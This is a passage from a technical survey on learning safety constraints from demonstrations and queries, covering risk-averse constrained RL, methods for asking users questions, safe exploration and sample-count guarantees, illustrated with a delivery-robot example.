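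Here $\mathrm{CVaR}_q$ is the average accumulated cost over the worst fraction $q$ of runs. The full objective also rewards the policy for varying its actions. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 10 in one run out of twenty and no cost in the others. Its average cost is 0.5 over all runs but 2 over the worst quarter, so with a limit of 1 it satisfies an ordinary constraint on average cost but violates the CVaR constraint.

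To calculate the CVaR, UAICRL needs the whole distribution of accumulated cost. A network estimates 64 quantiles of that distribution for each state. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the current state's quantiles to match the immediate cost plus the discounted distribution for the next state. In a grid world where the environment sometimes replaced the agent's move with a random one, the agent stayed farther from the forbidden cells under the resulting policy than under an ordinary one.

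Xu and Liu compared UAICRL with earlier methods on the same five robots with random noise in their movements. The table gives averages over four training runs. Malik, Anwar and colleagues published the single-estimate method in 2021. The reward counts only what the robot collected before breaking the rule.

| Task | $q$ in UAICRL | Violations, single estimate | Violations, variational | Violations, UAICRL | Reward, single estimate | Reward, variational | Reward, UAICRL |
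|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.25 | 67% | 57% | 7% | 343 | 615 | 1,714 |
| Pendulum | 0.25 | 93% | 91% | 52% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 965 | 642 | 1,314 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 167 | 92 | 400 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 90% | 88% | 86% | 91 | 106 | 177 |

UAICRL earned the most reward on every robot, but it reduced violations substantially only on the half-cheetah and the pendulum, the two tasks that used $q=0.25$. With $q=0.95$, the measure averages over nearly all runs and can exceed the ordinary average by only about 5 per cent. Five tasks are too few to prove that the choice of $q$ made the difference, and on the swimmer the agents struggled even when they knew the true rule.

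The limit $\epsilon$ was $10^{-8}$. When costs can't be negative, a limit this close to zero requires almost every run to be free of cost, whether it applies to the average or to the worst quarter of runs. The risk measure must therefore have its effect mainly during training, by giving more weight to rare costs. It does seem to have an effect, because when Xu and Liu gave the agents the true constraints, those trained with a CVaR over the worst quarter usually broke them less often than those trained on the average, although some became too cautious to earn much reward.

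### Generating extra trajectories

UAICRL handles uncertainty from lack of data separately, when it learns the constraint. It measures this epistemic uncertainty with dropout, as described earlier under posteriors, and adds a term to the training objective to reduce it.

In Xu and Liu's version, the term raises the entropy of the individual predictions. If half the dropout runs classify Z as certainly allowed and half as certainly forbidden, the term pushes all their predictions towards 50 per cent. The measured epistemic uncertainty falls from one bit to zero without any new information about Z. The effect is still cautious, because an action with a feasibility of 50 per cent has a cost of 0.5, far above the limit.

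UAICRL also generates extra trajectories to add to its training data. It trains one network on the experts' trajectories and another on those of the current policy. Each network assigns a "flow" to every action so that the total flow into each state equals the total flow out. Choosing actions in proportion to their flow produces new trajectories that tend to end where the recorded ones did. UAICRL labels each new trajectory as expert or non-expert behaviour, depending on which network produced it.

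In the grid worlds, this removed several false prohibitions that the single-estimate method had learned. With a 1 per cent chance of a random move, UAICRL broke the rules in 13, 9 and 34 per cent of runs on the three maps, compared with 33, 19 and 45 per cent for the best earlier method on each map. However, the generated trajectories contain no new evidence about what is allowed. Using them assumes that paths resembling the experts' are allowed too. A generated "expert" path that cuts through a forbidden cell would teach the learner to permit that cell.

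### Chance in the environment and doubt about the rule

The CVaR limit in UAICRL accounts only for randomness in the environment, so it does not protect against errors in the learned constraint. If the cost network wrongly permits Z, it assigns zero cost even to the worst quarter of simulated trips along Z. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise defines risk as harm from uncertainty in the environment.

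A driving test in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an agent confuses the two. A car could take a long safe route or a shortcut across three hazardous cells, and the shortcut ended in a crash about 27 per cent of the time. The agents planned from a fixed set of records that contained only a few observations of each hazardous cell. If the records included no crash, an agent that minimised CVaR with the estimated probabilities put the risk at zero and took the shortcut, so its aversion to risk made no difference.

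Another agent used a credal set, which contains every probability reasonably compatible with the records. Suppose a cell has five observations and no crash, and the set includes any crash probability that makes this record at least a tenth as likely as the best estimate does. The set then runs from 0 to 37 per cent. With fifty observations and no crash, its upper limit would be about 4.5 per cent. The agent minimised CVaR under the worst probability in the set and never crashed, however many observations it had.

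An agent with uncertain constraints can take the same precaution by applying its risk measure across the candidate constraints as well as across chance outcomes. Reinforcement learning already has similar methods. According to *BCPPO* (2026), Stachowicz and Levine applied CVaR to an ensemble of networks that each predict a distribution of returns, so the measure reflects both random variation and disagreement between the networks. For constraints, one could draw many candidates from the posterior, simulate runs under each and calculate the CVaR over all the runs together. On the delivery routes, with three trips by the noisily optimal couriers, 59 per cent of the pooled runs along Z would be violations, so every run in the worst quarter would be a violation.

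## Reducing the uncertainty by asking, exploring and observing

The methods so far take the couriers' records as given. But when roadworks close Y, the robot could phone the dispatcher and ask whether Z is allowed. It could also request a demonstration of some other delivery, or drive around and collect evidence itself. All of these take someone's time or risk a violation, so the robot needs a way to judge which are worthwhile.

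### The value of a question

A question is worth as much as it can be expected to improve the plan. Let $U(\pi\mid D)$ be the expected value of plan $\pi$ given the evidence $D$, with penalties deducted, and let $a$ be the answer to question $q$. The value of the question is then

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_\pi U(\pi\mid D,a)\Big]-\max_\pi U(\pi\mid D).$$

With Y closed and a penalty of 18, the robot's best plan without asking is to stay, which is worth 0. After three trips by the noisily optimal couriers, there is a 41 per cent chance that Z is allowed, in which case the robot can net 10. Asking about Z is therefore worth $0.41\times 10$, or about 4.1. X would net 16, but the chance that it is allowed is only 2 per cent, so asking about X is worth 0.3. The robot should ask about Z if doing so reduces its reward by less than 4.1. If the rules don't change, it can use the answer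 again whenever Y is closed, so with ten closures a year, asking is worth about 41 over the year.

The most uncertain state is not always the best one to ask about. On an ordinary day, when Y is open, asking about Z is worth nothing. The robot is about as uncertain about Z as it could be, but Z nets 10 and Y nets 14, so neither answer would change the plan. Asking about X is worth 0.04, because although X is almost certainly forbidden, there is a small chance that it is allowed and would save 2 on the trip.

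These figures are for a dispatcher who is always right. If one answer in twenty is wrong, Z still has a 7 per cent chance of being forbidden after the dispatcher has approved it. At that error rate, asking is worth 3.6 if the penalty is 18. If the penalty is above about 140, the robot would stay whatever the dispatcher said, so it would have no reason to ask.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can do badly if it requests demonstrations only where it is uncertain. Its agents learn rewards rather than constraints, by requesting demonstrations from chosen starting states. One grid world has a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. No action there is better than any other, so the demonstrator picks at random. An earlier method requests demonstrations where the demonstrator's actions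 are hardest to predict, so it chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

Bajgar and colleagues propose a method that chooses the demonstration that should reveal the most about whether the agent's current action in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. The method learned an optimal policy in the jail world within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. On a ten-by-ten grid with two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to states the agent is likely to visit needed about 50 single-action demonstrations to reach zero regret.

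They also prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations, assuming noisily optimal demonstrators with a known $\beta$. The bound is much too loose to plan with, exceeding a trillion demonstrations for a grid of that size with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9.

### Asking what the robot may change

The most direct question is whether a particular thing is allowed. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method for choosing such questions. (This Zhang is not the one who worked on CF-KKT.) In its example, a robot must turn off a switch in another room. The quickest path dirties a carpet. Two slower paths involve moving a box and opening a door, and a still slower one goes around the boxes but also needs the door open. The robot doesn't know whether its user minds any of these changes, so it treats each one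 as forbidden until the user permits it.

The robot first works out which permissions could matter:

1. It plans as if everything were permitted. The best path crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It plans again with the carpet off limits. The best path now moves box 1 and opens door 2, so these are relevant too.
3. It repeats this for every combination of the relevant features found so far, until no new ones appear.

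In the example, the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant. The robot is just as uncertain about a third box and another door, but no optimal plan would affect them, so it never asks about them. The number of plans to compute can double with each relevant feature, although a pruning rule removed 11 of the 16 combinations here.

Suppose the user is willing to answer only one query, about at most $k$ features. The robot chooses the set of features $Q$ with the smallest maximum regret:

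$$\mathrm{MR}(Q)=\max_{\pi'}\Big(V^{\pi'}-\max_{\pi\in\Pi(Q\cap F(\pi'))}V^{\pi}\Big).$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the value of plan $\pi$, $F(\pi')$ is the set of unknown features that plan $\pi'$ changes, and $\Pi(G)$ is the set of plans that change no unknown features outside $G$. The outer maximum is over the optimal plans from the first stage that need at most $k$ permissions. For each one, the robot supposes that the user would permit exactly what that plan needs, and calculates how much value it would lose by asking about $Q$ instead.

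To avoid checking every possible query, the algorithm starts with one query and finds the plan $\pi'$ that causes its maximum regret. It adds that plan's features to a pool and considers other queries from the pool, repeating this until the pool stops growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that this finds a query with the smallest maximum regret, and they confirmed it in 1,500 random rooms with ten carpets each. A simpler method that adds features greedily did almost as well when $k$ was small, but did worse when there were many more relevant features than the robot could ask about.

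Because the rule ignores probabilities, it can choose a poor question on the delivery routes. When Y is closed and the robot can ask only one question, asking about Z has a maximum regret of 16, because X might have been allowed. Asking about X has a maximum regret of 10. The robot therefore asks about X, although asking about Z is worth over ten times as much on average.

A poor choice of question does not make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes only what the user has permitted. At worst, it asks an unhelpful question. Designers can therefore use approximations to choose questions faster.

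### When no safe plan is known

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that starts without one. The robot asks about one feature at a time and tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. The designer has to supply the probability that each feature is permitted.

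One of their examples has two paths that share an uncertain feature. In delivery terms, both routes cross a bridge, then one goes through a courtyard and the other through a park. The bridge is allowed with probability 50 per cent, and the courtyard and the park with probability 60 per cent each. Asking about the bridge first takes 1.7 questions on average, because the robot can stop at once if the bridge is not allowed. A robot that starts with the courtyard or the park, because either is more likely to be allowed, and continues in the same way asks 2.24 questions on average.

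The algorithm finds the better order by keeping two lists. One contains what each route needs: {bridge, courtyard} and {bridge, park}. If every set on this list contains something forbidden, no safe route exists. The other list contains the smallest combinations of closures that would block every route: {bridge} and {courtyard, park}. If every set on that list contains something permitted, a safe route exists. The robot scores each feature by how much progress it expects on both lists:

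$$h(\phi)=p(\phi)\,\frac{\text{blocking sets containing }\phi}{\text{blocking sets left}}+(1-p(\phi))\,\frac{\text{routes containing }\phi}{\text{routes left}},$$

where $p(\phi)$ is the probability that $\phi$ is permitted. The bridge scores $0.5\times\tfrac12+0.5\times\tfrac22=0.75$, while the courtyard and the park score 0.5 each. After each answer, the robot updates both lists and calculates the scores again.

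This score can make the robot ask more questions than necessary when a safe route is unlikely. If the bridge has a 90 per cent chance of being allowed and the others have a 10 per cent chance each, the robot still asks about the bridge first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second heuristic also accounts for how likely it is that any safe route exists. With this heuristic, the robot asks about the courtyard first and needs 2.09 questions on average.

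In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both heuristics used nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, much longer than either heuristic took.

Both methods from Zhang and colleagues assume that the user answers truthfully and understands the features as the robot does. They also assume that permission for one feature is independent of permission for the others, which would be wrong if a single rule closed both the courtyard and the park. Under these assumptions, the robot never has to break a rule to learn about it. If the user gives permission by mistake, neither method can correct the error.

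### Requesting informative demonstrations

People can't always state a rule, even when they follow it reliably. The robot can then ask them to demonstrate a task in which the rule would affect what they do. On the delivery routes, it could ask a courier to serve the second customer, for whom Z is the cheaper route.

A posterior helps to choose such requests, as Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed for BICRL. The simplest measure is how much the sampled constraints differ on each state. If a fraction $p$ of the samples forbid a state, the variance of its label is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for Z and 0.02 for X. But by this measure, the designer would ask about Z even on days when Y is open. The designer can instead use BICRL's samples to estimate the value of each question, though this requires planning again for every possible answer. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations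 Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* suggests, as future work, also considering the severity of each violation when choosing questions.

Qiu and colleagues provide a tested method for continuous spaces, called GP-ACL. It requests demonstrations between start and goal points chosen so that the shortest path should press against an uncertain part of the boundary. Each round works as follows:

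1. Fit a Gaussian process to the boundary points found so far, and draw several complete constraint functions from it.
2. On the boundary of each sampled constraint, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, close to it but probably allowed.
4. Ask for a demonstration between them and add it to the data.

The best direction in the third step depends on the shape of the obstacle. If the obstacle bulges outwards, the start and goal should lie on opposite sides of the bulge, so that the demonstrator has to go around it. The program therefore moves slightly into the forbidden region and searches parallel to the boundary for the nearest allowed points. If the boundary curves the other way, it searches at right angles to the boundary instead. Since the true shape is unknown, the program makes both requests.

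Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing the start and goal points at random. The table shows the percentage of test points that each learned constraint misclassified. The point mass is an object that the controls can accelerate in any direction.

| System and obstacle | Chosen by GP-ACL | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle, obstacle 1 | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| Wheeled vehicle, obstacle 2 | 0% | 0.9% |
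| Wheeled vehicle, obstacle 3 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Quadrotor, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Point mass in three dimensions | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Point mass in a plane, rectangular obstacle | 2.4% | 3.1% |

GP-ACL was more accurate in every test, although its advantage was small for the rectangle, perhaps because a Gaussian process models boundaries as smooth. Most of the errors it avoided were near the edges of obstacles, which is useful for planning because short paths tend to run along those edges. The researchers also used the method on a real robot arm with one obstacle. They report better results than with random requests but give no error rates for this test.

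The method assumes that every demonstration is locally optimal. The simulated demonstrators solved the planning problem with the true constraint, but people would be less exact. For most start and goal points, the experiments required only a 55 per cent probability that the point was allowed, and for some only 30 per cent. A person might therefore be asked for a demonstration that starts or ends somewhere forbidden. Refusing would avoid breaking the rule and give strong evidence about that point, but the published algorithm does not use that evidence.

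### Testing options with noisy answers

Some rules have no clear boundary that a user could describe. For example, passengers may find one way of driving comfortable and another too aggressive, and may disagree with one another. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) treats this as finding the best acceptable option from a fixed list. Each option has a feature vector $x$ and a known reward $\theta^\top x$. It is acceptable if $\phi^\top x\le 0$, where the weights $\phi$ are unknown. Testing an option gives the value of $\phi^\top x$ plus random noise.

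Their algorithm, ACOL, estimates $\phi$ from the answers so far and computes a range of plausible values of $\phi^\top x$ for each option. An option is almost certainly unacceptable if its whole range is above zero, and almost certainly acceptable if its whole range is at or below zero. ACOL also drops any option with a lower reward than the best one it has confirmed as acceptable. It chooses further tests to reduce the uncertainty about the remaining options, and stops when there are none. On the delivery routes, it would drop Z while Y is open and consider it again when Y closes.

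Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed depends on the largest value of

$$\frac{\|x\|^2_{A^{-1}}}{(\phi^\top x)^2}$$

among the options whose reward is at least as high as that of the best acceptable one. The numerator measures how little the tests reveal about $x$, and the denominator is the squared distance from the limit. An option half as far from the limit therefore takes about four times as many tests to classify. In the worst case, ACOL needs no more tests than the best possible algorithm, apart from logarithmic factors. In one experiment, they added features that had nothing to do with the decision. Methods that tried to reduce uncertainty about every option needed more tests as a result, but ACOL did not.

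They also used the method in a driving simulator to pick a car's controller from a prepared list. The answers were yes or no, with the probability of each depending on how acceptable the controller was. ACOL needed about 100,000 answers to find the best acceptable controller while keeping its guarantee. Narrower confidence ranges, chosen by trial and error, reduced this to about 1,000, which is still a lot to ask of passengers. The narrower ranges caused no wrong choices in the experiments, but ACOL no longer had a guarantee.

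ACOL tolerates wrong answers as long as the errors are random and average out, but it would not detect a mistake that everyone shares. It also tests unacceptable options freely, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. When Lindner and colleagues restricted a similar algorithm to options it had confirmed as acceptable, it got stuck in every test environment except the one they had designed so that the acceptable options formed a connected range.

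### Exploring an environment with unknown dynamics

The inference that X is forbidden depends on knowing that X is shorter than Y. A robot new to the city may not know this, so it can't tell whether the couriers avoid X because of a rule or because X is slow. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) studies how an agent should explore to find out.

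They begin with the costs that would explain the expert's behaviour. The advantage $A(s,a)$ of an action is the extra reward from taking it once in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards. With a hard constraint, there are three cases:

- The expert's own actions have no cost.
- An action that the expert avoids despite a positive advantage must have a cost.
- All other actions have no cost, because the expert had no reason to choose them anyway.

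The feasible cost set contains every cost function that meets these conditions. At the depot, X has an advantage of 2 and Z has an advantage of −4, so the set contains every function that assigns a positive cost to X and none to Z. It is narrower than the version space, which also includes the candidate that forbids both. More exploration reduces the uncertainty about X but never indicates that Z might be forbidden, which is also the main weakness of a minimal constraint set.

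If the agent's model of the environment is wrong, so are its inferred costs. A robot that believes X has a travel cost of 7 will estimate its advantage as −1 and permit it. Yue and colleagues prove that for every true cost function $c$ in the feasible set, the estimated set contains a function $\hat c$ with

$$|c-\hat c|\ \le\ \gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)V^c\big|+\big|A-\hat A\big|\,\zeta.$$

Here $P$ gives the transition probabilities, $V^c$ is the expected future cost, $\zeta$ scales advantages into costs, and hats mark estimates. The first term comes from errors in predicting where actions lead. The second comes from errors in predicting how much reward the alternatives would bring, which also depend on how accurately the agent has estimated the expert's policy. Both shrink as the agent collects data, and the guaranteed upper bound on the error is roughly proportional to one over the square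 root of the number of visits to each state-action pair.

They propose two ways to choose where to explore. BEAR (bounded error aggregate reduction) replaces the task reward with a bound on the remaining error in the agent's cost estimates, so the agent goes where those estimates are least reliable. PCSE (policy-constrained strategic exploration) does the same, but considers only policies that might still be optimal, meaning those with an estimated reward close to the best and an estimated cost not far above the limit. It therefore avoids exploring places that no good policy would visit.

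With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a target error $\varepsilon$, the number of samples needed is at most of the order of

$$\text{BEAR:}\ \ \frac{\sigma^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2},\qquad
\text{PCSE:}\ \ \min\left\{\frac{\sigma^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{\sigma^2(6\varepsilon'+d)^2SA}{\Delta^2\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon'$ is the error after the previous round, $d$ is the limit on expected cost, and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in expected cost that separates an action from the best one. PCSE's bound is never worse than BEAR's, and it is better when the costs of different actions are clearly distinct. Both bounds are four times as high for half the error. They also rise steeply with the discount factor, because $\sigma$ contains another $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With everything else fixed, going from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$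 multiplies BEAR's bound by more than a million.

Yue and colleagues compared the two algorithms with random exploration and three other standard strategies in four grid worlds where 5 per cent of moves were random. PCSE needed the fewest samples, and the final policies were about equally good. In two of the grids, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's behaviour.

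The algorithms also require a lot from the expert. The agent observes an expert action in each state it visits, so the expert must supply one action for every sample. The theory assumes that the expert is exactly optimal and, if the constraint is soft, always chooses the same action in the same state.

Exploration itself can break the rules. BEAR ignores costs when choosing where to explore. PCSE limits them, but only according to its current estimate, which may be badly wrong at first. The theorems cover the accuracy of the final result and do not bound violations during exploration. On the delivery routes, the robot might have to drive along X to find out how long it takes, and so break the rule it is trying to infer. Both algorithms are therefore better suited to a simulator, or to places where a violation does no harm.

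### Exploring with a safe policy to fall back on

An agent that has to learn in the real world can limit the danger if it already knows one safe way of behaving. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present an algorithm called SOOPER that does this. It starts with a cautious policy, which might come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each step, it checks whether it could try a new action and still return to the cautious policy without exceeding the limit $d$ on total cost:

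$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{cost so far}}\ +\ \gamma^t\,\underbrace{Q_c(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{pessimistic future cost}}\ <\ d.$$

$Q_c$ estimates the cost of taking action $a_t$ now and following the cautious policy from then on. It is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. The agent takes the new action if the condition holds and follows the cautious policy otherwise.

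Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 4, and discounting is negligible. If the pessimistic estimate of a new action's future cost is 7, the total is 11, so the agent falls back. More data might later reduce the uncertainty and lower the estimate to 5, which brings the total to 9 and lets the agent try the action. The range of permitted behaviour therefore grows without the agent first having to exceed the limit.

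The agent plans its new behaviour in a learned model, where it can make mistakes without consequences. A simulated run ends as soon as the real agent would have to fall back on the cautious policy, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid the fallback when it can safely earn more without it. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so that it keeps collecting useful data.

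Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. They also prove that the average gap between the agent's reward and the best safe reward shrinks towards zero. The proofs require smooth dynamics, a model with reliable uncertainty estimates, and a safe fallback policy.

In five simulated control tasks, the agent began with a policy trained under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. The researchers then trained a small remote-controlled racing car to reach a point behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the real car learned to earn about twice the reward of its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

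The guarantee covers expected total cost, so serious violations can still happen occasionally. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states for future work. They list learning from safe demonstrations as a possible source of a cautious policy, so a method such as CoCoRL could provide that policy for an agent that doesn't know the constraints.

SOOPER needs no answers from people, but it must observe the costs it incurs. The racing car's tracking system can show when the car gets too close to a tyre. A delivery robot on Z would receive no such signal unless somebody complained or issued a fine. If the robot assumed the worst about Z, it would keep avoiding Z until someone told it that Z was allowed.

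## Working out how many demonstrations are enough and what is guaranteed

A robot that can keep requesting demonstrations needs to know when to stop. The answer depends on what the designer wants to promise, and three promises are easy to confuse:

- The learner never permits anything forbidden.
- The learner rarely forbids anything allowed.
- The robot loses little reward compared with the best plan that obeys the rules.

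A robot that forbids everything and never leaves the depot commits no violations, but it earns no reward. The reward a learner loses depends on which places it wrongly forbids, not just how many. Wrongly forbidding one bridge can lose nearly all the reward, even if wrongly forbidding a hundred dead ends loses none.

### Learning from safe examples alone

Suppose the permitted part of a city is a rectangle with sides running north-south and east-west, and the learner has a list of addresses where couriers have delivered. The learner permits only the smallest rectangle that contains them all. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, as the notes for UT Austin's *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory* (2005) explain. The learner therefore never permits a forbidden point, however few examples it has.

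More examples only reduce over-restriction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable share of permitted deliveries that the learner wrongly forbids, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of exceeding that share because of an unlucky sample. It is then enough to have

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

independent examples. With both numbers at 5 per cent, that is 351. Lecture notes from Princeton University describe the idea behind the proof, which uses four strips:

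1. Inside the true rectangle, mark a strip along each side, just wide enough to contain a share $\varepsilon/4$ of the deliveries.
2. If at least one example falls in each strip, the learned rectangle reaches into all four. Everything it wrongly forbids then lies in the strips, which together contain at most a share $\varepsilon$.
3. All $m$ examples miss a given strip with probability $(1-\varepsilon/4)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m/4}$.
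4. The probability that they miss at least one of the four is therefore at most $4e^{-\varepsilon m/4}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

A box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ sides, so $2n$ replaces the 4 in both places.

| Permitted region | Largest share wrongly forbidden | Failure probability | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 5% | 5% | 351 |
| Rectangle | 5% | 0.5% | 535 |
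| Rectangle | 1% | 5% | 1,753 |
| Six-dimensional box | 5% | 5% | 1,316 |

Raising the confidence takes few additional examples, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm, but cutting the error to a fifth takes five times as many examples. Chou and colleagues needed only seven demonstrations for their six-dimensional box because they also assumed the demonstrations were optimal, which let them locate an edge from a path that pressed against it. A random safe example helps locate an edge only if it falls close to that edge.

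The 5 per cent is a share of the couriers' deliveries, not of the map or of the robot's future work. If 3 per cent of the couriers' deliveries go to an industrial estate, the learner can forbid the whole estate and still meet the guarantee, but a robot assigned there could do nothing. None of the couriers' trips use Z, so wrongly forbidding Z adds nothing to the measured error, even after 351,000 trips along Y. The examples must also be independent, so 351 positions from one trip don't count as 351 examples.

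The guarantee against violations is much stronger. It holds at every point, so a planner that searches for high reward can't find an exception, whereas the optimisers in Thind and colleagues' experiments did. The guarantee fails if the permitted area isn't a rectangle, for example because there is a forbidden park in the middle. It also fails if one courier makes an illegal delivery, because that can stretch the learned rectangle over a large forbidden area.

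### Which constraints allow this

Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, studied a learner that sees only safe examples and must choose its answer from a hypothesis class of candidate permitted sets. The learner must never permit anything forbidden and must rarely forbid anything allowed. Natarajan proved that a reasonable number of examples is enough exactly when the class meets two conditions. The number of candidates must not grow too fast with the size of the problem, and the overlap of any two candidates must also be in the class, unless it is empty.

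Suppose two candidates fit and every example lies in the overlap, the area that both permit. The learner can't tell which candidate is true, so to be safe it may permit only points in the overlap. If the examples cover the whole overlap, the learner must also permit nearly all of it. It therefore needs a candidate that matches the overlap, and the class may not contain one.

Rectangles meet this condition, because the overlap of two rectangles is a rectangle. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) lists other classes that meet it, including boxes in any number of dimensions and convex regions with flat sides. For all of these classes, the learner returns the smallest candidate that contains the examples, known as their closure. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that no algorithm can learn these classes from substantially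 fewer examples. A grid on which any set of cells may be permitted also meets the condition, and there the closure is the set of visited cells. For a five-by-five grid, Natarajan's formula gives 407 examples with both numbers at 5 per cent.

The restricted zone in the south-west corner of a district does not meet the condition. After a delivery 4 kilometres east and 6 kilometres north of the corner, the zone could be 4 kilometres wide and run the full height of the district, or it could be 6 kilometres high and run the full width. Only a zone covering the entire district contains both, so a learner that must choose one zone has to forbid the whole district or risk a violation.

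A version space avoids this problem, because the learner can permit the guaranteed-safe area without having to pick one zone. But Natarajan's theorem no longer limits the number of examples needed. Suppose all the addresses lie along a road running from north-west to south-east. For any address, some possible zone reaches that address and no other. A delivery to one address therefore can't prove that another is safe, and the learner permits only the addresses that couriers have visited.

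### How many demonstrators CoCoRL needs

CoCoRL permits only mixtures of the demonstrators' expected features, so if the learner knows those features exactly, it is safe however few demonstrators there are. More demonstrators reduce the regret. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves that the regret on a new task is zero with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of demonstrated policies reaches

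$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-\delta/N)},$$

where $N$ is the number of corners of the true safe set, or an upper limit on it. With 10 corners and a failure probability of 0.1, this gives 459.

Corners matter because a reward that is linear in the features is always highest at one of them. The proof assumes that every demonstrator is optimal and that the new task comes from the same distribution as theirs. Let $p$ be the probability that a random task has its best policy at a particular corner. The robot can lose reward there only if the new task's best policy is at that corner and none of the $k$ demonstrators showed it, which has probability $p(1-p)^k$. If this is at most $\delta/N=0.01$ for each of the 10 corners, the total probability of losing reward is at most 0.1. Corners with $p\le 0.01$ meet the limit for any $k$. For the others, the chance that no demonstrator showed the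 corner is at most $0.99^k$, which falls below 0.01 at $k=459$.

This count is higher than necessary, since 37 demonstrators are enough. The product $p(1-p)^k$ is largest when $p=1/(k+1)$, and with $k=37$ this maximum is below 0.01.

The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features. A square has 4 corners, a cube has 8, and a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 but only 20 sides. In general, a region with $n$ flat sides in $d$ dimensions can have on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ corners. With 1,024 corners, the published formula requires almost 95,000 demonstrators, and the tighter calculation requires about 3,800.

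If the demonstrators are only noisily optimal, the published bound is too large to be useful for planning. It exceeds $10^{22}$ demonstrators with $\beta=1$, five features, 10 corners and a discount factor of 0.9. The bound for exactly optimal demonstrators also has a weakness: it allows a large loss on a rare type of task, because the probability is taken over all tasks.

### How many trajectories per demonstrator

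In practice, the learner has to estimate each demonstrator's expected features by averaging recorded trajectories. Errors in the averages can make CoCoRL permit a policy that slightly exceeds a limit. According to the paper, the excess is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if there are more than

$$\frac{d\,\ln(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

trajectories for each policy. Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of cost limits, $k$ the number of policies and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With 5 features, 2 limits, 100 policies, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this gives about 20,700.

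However, the proof contains a mistake. It uses an inequality that depends on the square of the range of possible values, but leaves out the square. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. The correct requirement is then

$$\frac{\ln(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

or about 41,500 trajectories per policy and more than 4 million in total. The logarithm is there because all $nk$ cost estimates have to be accurate at once, and it grows slowly, so doubling the number of policies adds only 8 per cent. Halving the tolerance quadruples the requirement. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 multiplies it by 100, because costs then add up over a much longer period.

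Few designers will have that many recordings of each demonstrator. The paper also describes a stricter construction that permits a policy only if it would belong to the set for every value of the features within the margins of error. This restores exact safety with high probability, but with few trajectories the permitted set can be empty. The alternative is to make an extra assumption, such as that every recorded trajectory was safe.

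If the demonstrators are optimal, CoCoRL can also identify some policies that must be forbidden, because some demonstrator would have preferred them under every reward that explains that demonstrator's choice. Policies that are neither permitted nor provably forbidden remain undetermined, and the paper suggests using them to measure how ambiguous the demonstrations are. This measure may be a more practical way to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations than the worst-case formulas.

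Methods that turn the rules into a reward may fail no matter how many demonstrations they get. Suppose each of two loading bays may receive at most half the deliveries, and the robot can't remember which bay it used last. The only policy that obeys this limit is to choose a bay at random each time, with equal probability. A reward that makes this policy optimal must value the bays equally, but then always using the same bay is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

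### Guarantees from sampled constraints

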